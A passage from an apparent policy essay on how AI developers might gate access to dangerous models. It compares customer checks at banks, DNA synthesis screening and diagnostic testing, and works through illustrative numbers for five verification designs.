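Those figures describe customers whom banks had already accepted. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested how banks decide whom to accept. They set up shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business, and emailed banks around the world to ask for accounts. Some companies looked innocuous. Others had features that international rules associate with corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and under those rules banks are supposed to examine them more closely.

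The banks replied, offered their services and properly identified the companies' owners at nearly the same rates whatever the risk. The amount of money on offer also made no difference, which is hard to explain if banks were knowingly accepting risk for profit. Findley and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that staff follow a standard routine for every enquiry. The banks made these offers by email before opening any account, so some may have checked more closely later.

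Any gate that relies on reviewers' judgement could have this problem. A developer could write a careful policy on which applicants deserve more scrutiny, but its reviewers might still ask everybody for the same three documents. FinCEN (2026) acknowledged a related weakness in April, noting that existing rules set no standard for whether a bank's programme is effective. It proposed a rule to make these programmes focus on preventing crime instead of on technical compliance.

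### Why banks drop lawful customers

Banks also turn away whole groups of customers without assessing each customer, which is called de-risking. The US Treasury published a strategy on it in 2023. In Rosenberg (2023), *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, the official responsible for the strategy said profitability was the main reason banks did this.

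The customers who suffer include businesses that handle a lot of cash and firms that send migrants' earnings home. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border (±11 percentage points) limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high risk, because those customers drew more attention from regulators. RegReport's *GAO recaps ‘de-risking’ findings in hearing, again suggests review of BSA/AML rules* (2018) adds that firms sending money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia had lost accounts because of the extra monitoring they required. These sources don't show how many of the rejected customers were honest, but a rule that covers a whole trade will catch honest firms.

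A hypothetical bank earns $5,000 a year from a small firm that sends money to Somalia, but has to spend $8,000 a year monitoring it. Closing the account would save the bank $3,000 a year and cost the firm and the families it serves $50,000 a year. The bank would close the account even if it were certain that the firm was honest, so a more accurate risk score would prevent this wrongful exclusion only if it also made monitoring cheaper.

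The firm could offer to pay the missing $3,000, but the bank also has to consider penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. If the bank sees a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that this account will lead to a $1 billion penalty, that adds $10,000 to its expected annual costs. It usually pays nothing for refusing an honest customer. One bank told GAO's researchers that it had stopped serving such firms to stay in good standing with its regulator, and that these firms offered "very little reward", according to Radical Compliance's *Report Flags ‘Derisking Risk’ in Banking Sector* (2018).

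A commentary on LexBlog calls the Treasury's explanation "arguably circular", since accounts are unprofitable partly because of what the rules require banks to spend on them.

An AI developer can be in the same position. In the earlier example, a check costs $100 and access is worth $500 to a legitimate user. If the developer makes $60 a year from an independent researcher's subscription, checking the researcher is clearly worthwhile overall, but it loses the developer $40 in the first year. The developer also takes the blame if the researcher then misuses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic confine most independent researchers to their lower tiers, perhaps as much because of the cost of checking them as because of any danger they pose.

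De-risking can make misuse harder to detect. Rosenberg warned that it drives money out of the regulated system. Similarly, if a researcher is refused access and turns to an open-weight model, nobody keeps records of their use.

### Checking scientists who order DNA

Companies that synthesise DNA ask for more proof when an order looks more dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes the usual practice. For a harmless sequence, the company checks that the customer belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company looks into the customer's identity, scientific background and project. It often also asks for documents about the customer's institution and an approval signed by the institution's biosafety officer.

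The order triggers the closer check, so most scientists never face one, whatever their nationality or employer. A developer could do the same by asking approved users for further proof only when they first request something more dangerous.

US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that companies verify that every recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate, including a laboratory that receives DNA somebody else ordered. It also recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers, and that makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory synthesise DNA itself, check their customers.

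In 2024, the government tried to strengthen such checks with a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screen. The executive order behind it was rescinded in January 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. In May 2025, another order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still listed a new version as forthcoming in September 2026.

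The 2024 framework let companies declare their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that this left dangerous gaps and asks for outside assessors who test how screening performs under pressure. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory and add audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

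An AI developer cannot tell how many of its approved users are malicious, but it could test its reviewers by paying outsiders to apply with invented companies, borrowed credentials and false projects, much as Findley and colleagues did with banks. If 12 of 40 of them got in, the developer would know that its reviewers miss roughly 30% of similarly skilled impostors. It would still not know how many real impostors apply or whether they are more skilled.

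### Three proposals for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello apply the DNA companies' approach to AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. The proof a user needs depends on how dangerous the tool is and how the user gets it. People who use a tool on the developer's servers need less proof than those who download the full model, because the developer keeps control of the tool and can monitor what they do. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

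| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

An institutional email address can be enough to show that someone is a legitimate user. To show a reason for access, the user might provide government identification and a record of publications. To verify a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or call one of the user's colleagues who knows about the work.

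A researcher without an institution can qualify at the lower levels by belonging to a relevant group or giving a reasonable explanation. Carter and Butchello want this flexibility because their interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than software, to assess the evidence. But an impostor can also write a reasonable explanation, and AI makes that easier. At the highest level, the suggested evidence is mostly institutional, so a lone researcher would have trouble downloading the model but might still be able to use the hosted version.

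Small developers may not be able to run these checks. Carter and Butchello point out that academic groups often lack the money and stable staff to verify users year after year, and suggest shared platforms that would verify users for many tools. Sharing a platform would spread the fixed costs of verification, which are also a burden for small banks.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) assigns most of the vetting to universities, companies and other research institutions. A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the work. The developer keeps a list of trusted institutions and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. Such lists barely burden honest users, but they rarely stop anyone. The median match rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

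Monitoring follows in two layers. In the first, software compares each design the model produces with known pathogens and dangerous functions, and staff judge any match against the user's declared purpose. A reviewer lets an influenza vaccine researcher continue after producing something that resembles a viral protein, but looks more closely if the same result comes from someone who claims to study mitochondria. The second layer checks for patterns over months. A person always decides whether to suspend an account.

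Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside institutions to have independent access to the most dangerous tools. An institution could sponsor an outsider, but it would have to vet and supervise them, and any misuse would damage its standing. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk.

The banking evidence suggests otherwise. A university that sponsors an unaffiliated researcher gains little from the work and puts its own scientists' access at risk, so it has the same reasons to refuse as a bank dealing with a small money-transfer firm. Its refusal may show only that the compliance office wanted to avoid the trouble.

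Feldman and colleagues also propose that developers share lists of users and institutions that have lost access. This would stop a malicious user from moving to another company, but it would also spread one developer's mistakes to the others. Feldman and colleagues leave the design of appeals to whoever adopts the scheme. US banks can already share information about suspected money laundering, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing.

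Under Wybitul's 2025 proposal, the proof a user must provide depends on the information they request rather than the tool they use. In his pathogen biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, but users need an identity check for common gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for answers about viral surface proteins. To draw up the categories, experts would break a dangerous activity into its parts and judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends, though some parts may be essential to both.

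This burdens users less than gating the whole tool, since those who never ask a high-risk question don't need the certificate. But it works only if a classifier recognises which category an answer belongs to. Wybitul suggests that developers manually approve researchers who cannot get a certificate where they live, until regional authorities provide an alternative. That is fairer than refusing them outright, but it brings back the expensive individual reviews that banks avoid by de-risking.

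### Identity, affiliation and intent

All these schemes rest partly on the idea that checking customers deters malicious ones. Identity and affiliation checks confirm who customers are and where they work, but not what they intend to do, which is what a developer most wants to know.

The table below sets out how different malicious users would fare. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Malicious user | Identity check | Affiliation check | What could still expose them |
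|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using their own name | Passes, but leaves a trail | Fails | A refusal is likely |
| Outsider using someone else's identity | Sometimes passes | Passes only if that person has a suitable job | A call to the employer |
| Owner of a front institution | Passes | Sometimes passes | A check on who owns and funds it |
| Insider at a real institution | Passes | Passes | Monitoring, or a colleague's report |
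| Thief using an approved account | Already passed by the real user | Already passed by the real user | Login security, or a sudden change in use |

Stolen access is a familiar problem for banks. FinCEN runs a programme that helps recover money lost to online fraud, and its partners froze $182 million in fiscal year 2025. Half of that came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a trusted contact so that a genuine customer sends the payment. Another $21 million came from criminals who had taken over customers' accounts. In both kinds of fraud, the bank may have checked the victim's identity correctly. These figures cover only frozen money, not total losses, so they don't show how common each type of fraud is.

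Insiders are even harder to guard against. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this problem, and that a scientist with a genuine post could do legitimate work while slowly testing the limits. They also accept that a state could set up a front institution. They think the scheme mainly deters people acting alone and makes misuse harder for everyone else.

The effect on a lone outsider depends on how much they fear being traced. Suppose access is worth $5,000 to a criminal who would pay $200,000 to avoid prosecution. If applying under their own name raises the chance of prosecution by five percentage points, it costs them the equivalent of $10,000, so they stay away. If they can borrow an identity for $500, they apply. The check also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for a government that will protect them.

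There is little evidence that customer checks deter people. An open letter supporting mandatory DNA screening, reposted by HEAL Security, states that awareness of traceability deters misuse, which is plausible but not a measurement. The figures from tax investigations are better evidence of a different benefit, which is that suspects leave records. If somebody had filed a report on the main suspect in 88.6% of cases, most of these suspects had used the financial system despite its checks and left records there. However, criminals deterred by the checks would not appear in those cases, so the figure cannot show that deterrence fails.

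Records are also less useful to an AI developer than to a bank, because a bank can sometimes reverse the damage. In 2025, victims reported $363 million of losses to FinCEN's recovery programme, and its partners froze half of the money and returned $95.5 million of it. A developer that discovers a malicious user can close the account and help the police, but it cannot take back an exploit or a protein design the user has already copied.

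## Five gate designs compared on the same numbers

A developer can compare prediction, ordeals and verification by applying each of them to the same applicants. Suppose again that 100,000 people apply, 50 of them malicious, and that the developer is choosing between five designs:

- A, prediction alone: the developer refuses everyone whom a predictor flags. The predictor flags 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones.
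- B, a flat ordeal: everyone goes through $100 worth of trouble, which deters 10% of legitimate users and no malicious ones.
- C, verification for all: everyone has to prove their standing. 20% of legitimate users cannot do so, and 10% of malicious ones can.
- D, prediction then verification: the developer admits everyone the predictor does not flag, and offers verification to the rest.
- E, both: an applicant must avoid a flag and also pass verification.

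All of these inputs are illustrative, as are the dollar figures that follow. No developer has published such rates for a real gate, so the exercise is mainly useful for showing which inputs change the ranking. The best design is the one with the smallest loss:

loss = *H* × *M* + *v* × *L* + *K*

Here *M* is the number of malicious users admitted and *H* is the harm each one does. *L* is the number of legitimate users excluded and *v* is the value each one loses. *K* is the burden of the process on applicants and reviewers.

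| Design | Malicious users admitted (of 50) | Legitimate users excluded (of 99,950) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Prediction alone | 5 | 4,998 |
| B. Flat ordeal | 50 | 9,995 |
| C. Verification for all | 5 | 19,990 |
| D. Prediction then verification | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| E. Both | 0.5 | 23,988 |

Fractional counts are averages. Under D, the predictor misses 5 malicious applicants, who get in unchecked, and 4.5 of the 45 it flags pass verification. A fifth of the 4,998 flagged legitimate applicants fail verification. Under E, a tenth of the 5 malicious applicants the predictor misses get in, but only 76% of legitimate applicants (95% × 80%) pass both steps.

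The flat ordeal admits more malicious users than D and excludes more legitimate ones. Verification for all admits as many malicious users as prediction alone and excludes four times as many legitimate ones. Among the other three designs, admitting fewer malicious users means excluding more legitimate ones. Choosing A over D excludes 888 more legitimate users for each additional malicious user kept out. Choosing E over A excludes 4,220 more legitimate users for each additional malicious user kept out.

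Doctors often test in the same order as design D. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, gives the example of HIV, where a sensitive first test picks out everyone who might be infected and a more specific second test confirms who is. The second test can be slow or expensive because few people need it. Under D, about 5,000 applicants go through verification instead of 100,000.

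### Adding up the losses

Suppose access is worth $500 to a legitimate user, verification costs $100 per person in applicants' and reviewers' time, and prediction costs nothing. The people who give up because of the flat ordeal lose $50 each on average, because they value access least. The table gives the total loss in millions of dollars for three levels of harm per malicious user.

| Design | Loss before any misuse | Harm of $100,000 | Harm of $1 million | Harm of $10 million |
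|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 |
| A. Prediction alone | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| B. Flat ordeal | 9.5 | 14.5 | 59.5 | 509.5 |
| C. Verification for all | 20.0 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| D. Prediction then verification | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 96.0 |
| E. Both | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 27.0 |

Design D is best at the lowest level of harm, A at the middle level and E at the highest. Half of C's $20 million loss is the cost of the checks, and most of that money is spent on checking people who pass.

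D does worse than A at the middle level because a second chance for flagged applicants is worthwhile only if the checks are very accurate, as in the earlier example. Here the second chance admits another 4.5 malicious users, who do $4.5 million of harm, and saves legitimate users only about $1.5 million after the cost of the checks. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes early work showing that an additional medical test can also make a sequence of tests worse overall, depending on the tests' accuracy and the harm from each kind of mistake.

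### When malicious applicants adapt

Suppose malicious applicants learn what the predictor looks for, so it catches only 50% of them. Prediction alone then admits 25 malicious users instead of 5, and D admits 27.5. E admits 2.5, and verification for all still admits 5. The number of legitimate users excluded does not change under any design.

Better verification could do little to improve design D. Even a perfect check would leave 25 malicious users with access, because the predictor never selects them for checking.

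Verification for all (C) now keeps out 20 more malicious users than prediction alone (A), but also 14,992 more legitimate ones. If the developer counts only these errors, C beats A when the harm from one malicious admission exceeds the benefit of access to about 750 legitimate users. Including the $10 million cost of checking everyone raises that threshold to the benefit to about 1,750 users, or $875,000. At that level of harm, E is slightly better than both.

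Attackers can also get better at passing verification. If 30% of them passed instead of 10%, C would admit 15 attackers. Before counting the cost of the checks, it would then beat A only if the harm from one malicious admission exceeded the benefit to about 1,500 legitimate users.

If misuse would do more harm, a developer could lower the predictor's threshold instead of adding verification. At the lowest threshold in the earlier example, the predictor caught 49 of 50 malicious applicants and flagged 19,100 legitimate ones. Refusing everyone it flagged would cost legitimate users $9.6 million, less than half of E's loss before any misuse. Lowering the threshold this far would be better than both A and E when the harm per malicious user is between about $1.8 million and $25 million.

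The lower threshold depends on malicious applicants looking different from everyone else. If 25 of them have learned to look ordinary, it flags them only as often as it flags legitimate applicants, and about 20 still get in. Adaptation is therefore at least as strong a reason to require verification from everyone as severe harm is.

### When both checks fail on the same people

The figures for D and E assume that the two checks make independent errors. This means a malicious applicant who gets past the predictor is no more likely than any other malicious applicant to pass verification, and a legitimate applicant whom the predictor flags is no more likely than any other legitimate applicant to lack credentials. Neither assumption is very plausible. A malicious insider at a respected laboratory could pass both checks easily, while a legitimate self-taught researcher with a new account might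 fail both.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, includes the formula needed to correct for this. If two checks catch shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of malicious applicants, the share that both catch is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *c*

where *c* is the covariance, which is positive when the checks tend to catch the same people. According to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, *c* can be no larger than the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂ minus their product. With two checks that each catch 90%, the limit is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The same formula works for the errors on legitimate applicants.

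| | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| D: malicious users admitted | 9.5 | 5 |
| D: legitimate users excluded | 1,000 | 4,998 |
| E: malicious users admitted | 0.5 | 5 |
| E: legitimate users excluded | 23,988 | 19,990 |

At the greatest overlap, E admits as many malicious users as prediction alone and excludes four times as many legitimate ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for layers of AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is 10%.

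Overlap among malicious applicants helps D, because the people it sends to verification are then the ones most likely to fail. But D does worse when there is overlap among legitimate applicants, since more of those it sends to verification are unable to complete it.

A partial overlap between the errors is more realistic. If half of the malicious applicants who get past the predictor also have convincing credentials, E admits 2.5 of them instead of 0.5. E then beats A only if each malicious user does at least $7.8 million of harm, compared with $4.3 million if the errors are independent. If half of the flagged legitimate applicants lack credentials, D excludes about 2,500 people instead of 1,000.

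A developer that has tested its predictor and its verification process only separately cannot tell how much their errors overlap. Fanshawe and colleagues point out the same problem in medicine when researchers have evaluated each test only on its own.

### Legitimate users without credentials

The 20% of legitimate users who cannot pass verification matter far more in some designs than in others.

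| Share of legitimate users who cannot pass | Excluded under C | Excluded under D | Excluded under E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,998 | 250 | 9,745 |
| 20% | 19,990 | 1,000 | 23,988 |
| 40% | 39,980 | 1,999 | 42,979 |

D is the least sensitive to the share of legitimate users without credentials because it requires proof only from the 5% of legitimate users whom the predictor flags. For C, that share largely determines whether the design is sensible. When the predictor catches only half of malicious applicants and 10% of legitimate users lack credentials, C beats A on errors alone if a malicious admission outweighs 250 exclusions. With the same predictor and 40% lacking credentials, a malicious admission must outweigh about 1,750 exclusions.

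The share could differ a lot between professions and countries. It also includes people who have credentials but would rather not show them. One of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

Accepting other kinds of proof can reduce the share of legitimate users who cannot pass. For biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello suggest accepting participation in conferences or a profile on ORCID, a public register of researchers. A developer could also let established professionals vouch for applicants. If these alternatives let three quarters of the legitimate users without a credential qualify, the share would fall from 20% to 5%. Under C, that would admit another 14,992 people and be worth $7.5 million to them.

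The alternatives would also help some impostors. Suppose they raise the share of malicious applicants who can pass from 10% to 15%. The next table compares the gain to legitimate users with the extra malicious admissions, leaving out the cost of running the alternative route.

| Design | Gain to legitimate users | Extra malicious users admitted | Worthwhile if each does less harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
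| C. Verification for all | $7.5 million | 2.5 | $3.0 million |
| D. Prediction then verification | $0.37 million | 2.25 | $170,000 |
| E. Both | $7.1 million | 0.25 | $28 million |

The break-even values differ so much because different people use peer vouching in each design. Under D, everyone who needs it has already been flagged, and nearly 1% of them are malicious. Under E, it helps only people without a flag, of whom about one in 19,000 is malicious. Peer vouching is therefore a good way to make a strict gate less strict, but a risky way to let flagged applicants overturn their flags.

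### How the best design changes with severity

The table below gives the range of harm per malicious user for which each choice has the smallest loss. The choices also include having no gate and admitting nobody. The predictor's threshold stays fixed, errors are again independent, and 20% of legitimate users cannot pass verification.

| Best choice | Predictor catches 90% | Predictor catches 50% |
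|---|---|---|
| No gate | Under $25,000 | Under $45,000 |
| D. Prediction then verification | $25,000 to $330,000 | $45,000 to $600,000 |
| A. Prediction alone | $330,000 to $4.3 million | $600,000 to $870,000 |
| E. Both | $4.3 million to $56 million | $870,000 to $11 million |
| Admit nobody | Over $56 million | Over $11 million |

GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* similarly concludes, without numbers, that if the potential harm greatly outweighs the benefit, restrictions may be justified even when they prevent a good deal of legitimate use. The table also shows that if applicants can fool a developer's predictor, the developer should start using stricter gates at a lower level of harm.

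The number of malicious applicants matters as much as the harm each one does. If there were 5 instead of 50, every threshold in the table would be about ten times higher. D is the best design against fifty vandals who would each do $100,000 of damage, while E is best against a single applicant who would do $1 billion. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the total harm its malicious applicants would do, but doesn't need to know how many there are, to rank the designs.

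The value of access also changes the ranking. If access were worth $5,000 to each legitimate user instead of $500, and the predictor caught 90% of malicious applicants, D would remain the best choice up to a harm of $4.3 million, and E would become best only above $23 million. A more dangerous tier may also be much more useful to defenders, so it does not automatically need a stricter gate.

Two tiers of the same model can therefore need different gates. A developer might admit most people to a tier that only explains published vulnerabilities and ask for proof from the few it flags. It might require both a clean record and strong credentials from everyone who wants to use a tier that helps alter viruses.

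A lower tier works only if users cannot combine what they get from it into something more dangerous. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes such a weakness in the licensing of radioactive materials. Investigators created three fictitious companies, rented empty premises and applied for licences to hold an amount just below the threshold for stricter controls. Officials turned down two after visiting the premises. The third got a licence, which the investigators used to arrange purchases that together exceeded the threshold. A developer should likewise judge a lower tier by the most harmful thing someone could assemble from many permitted answers.

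The five designs also leave out timing. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. Giving the bank access first lets it repair some of them before the attacker can start. Depending on the costs, the best policy can be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone immediately. When wide access is more valuable, delaying it loses more, which can justify a shorter head start. For a cybersecurity tier, a strict gate that lasts three months may therefore be better than a moderate one that lasts for years.

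### What a developer would have to measure

Replacing the illustrative inputs would take several kinds of evidence.

| Input | Illustrative value | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users flagged | 5% | Run the predictor on professionals whose work the developer has already confirmed |
| Legitimate users who cannot pass verification | 20% | Ask a random sample of those professionals to try |
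| Legitimate users deterred by an ordeal | 10% | Randomly assign longer and shorter forms |
| Value of access | $500 | Offer some approved users money to give it up for a month |
| Cost of verification | $100 | Record the time that applicants and reviewers spend |
| Malicious users flagged | 90% or 50% | Send in covert test applicants, and check later cases of misuse |
| Malicious users who pass verification | 10% | Send in covert test applicants |
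| Overlap between the two kinds of error | None | Put the same people through both checks |
| Number of malicious applicants | 50 | Count confirmed cases, which gives only a minimum |
| Harm per malicious user | $100,000 to $10 million | Study past incidents, and subtract what the user could have done with other tools |

The first five are fairly easy to measure because they concern people with no reason to hide. The last two will probably remain rough estimates.

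Covert testing needs more than a few attempts to estimate how often a gate fails. One success in GAO's three attempts shows that the licensing process had a weakness, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 1% to 91%. If 10 of 100 test applicants got through a developer's gate, the interval would be 5% to 18%. Tests by email can be much larger. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes an experiment in which researchers posed as 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails requesting anonymous companies to 3,771 firms that set up companies.

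The tests should also cover ways of bypassing the application. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO's investigators later skipped the licensing process and forged licences from images they found online. Two sellers accepted their orders for radioactive material, but a third order failed because somebody recognised the forgery. An AI developer could test whether a reseller accepts a forged approval or whether support staff hand over an approved user's account.

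Refusals need a random audit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes one that US unemployment insurance has used since 2001. Each week, states draw a random sample of the claims they have denied, and investigators recheck the facts. A state samples 150 denials based on past earnings, 150 based on the reason for leaving a job and 150 based on other conditions. *Workers Denied*, by the worker advocacy group NELP, draws on a decade of these audits and reports that 9% to 19% of denials were improper.

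The unemployment auditors look only at the reason for the denial. An AI developer's audit should examine the whole case, because even if the developer refused someone for a bad reason, there might also have been a good reason to refuse them.

Nearly all applicants who are refused under prediction alone are legitimate, so an audit of 150 refusals would find one or two malicious applicants on average and has a 26% chance of finding none. The audit is mainly useful for estimating how many legitimate users the gate excludes and for finding out who they are.

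Reviewing only the people who appeal would take less work but could give misleading results, because confident applicants and those with good documents are more likely to appeal. This is a form of the selective labels problem described earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias.

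Data from admitted users alone can also hide unfairness. Suppose a gate refuses 2% of legitimate applicants from large firms and 40% of legitimate independent researchers. If admitted users from both groups almost never misuse the model, the developer's records will look the same for both. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a decision rule trained to look fair among accepted people can learn to mask the true disparity.

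The developer also has to decide what counts as an error. Food assistance auditors check denied and terminated cases too, but according to New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, they record an error if the notice to the household is unclear, even when the denial was correct. In USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* figures for 2024, the error rate was 18% in Idaho and 82% in Georgia, but because these rates include unclear notices, they do not show how many eligible people either state turned away. A developer should count wrong decisions and poor explanations separately, because only wrong decisions belong in *L*.
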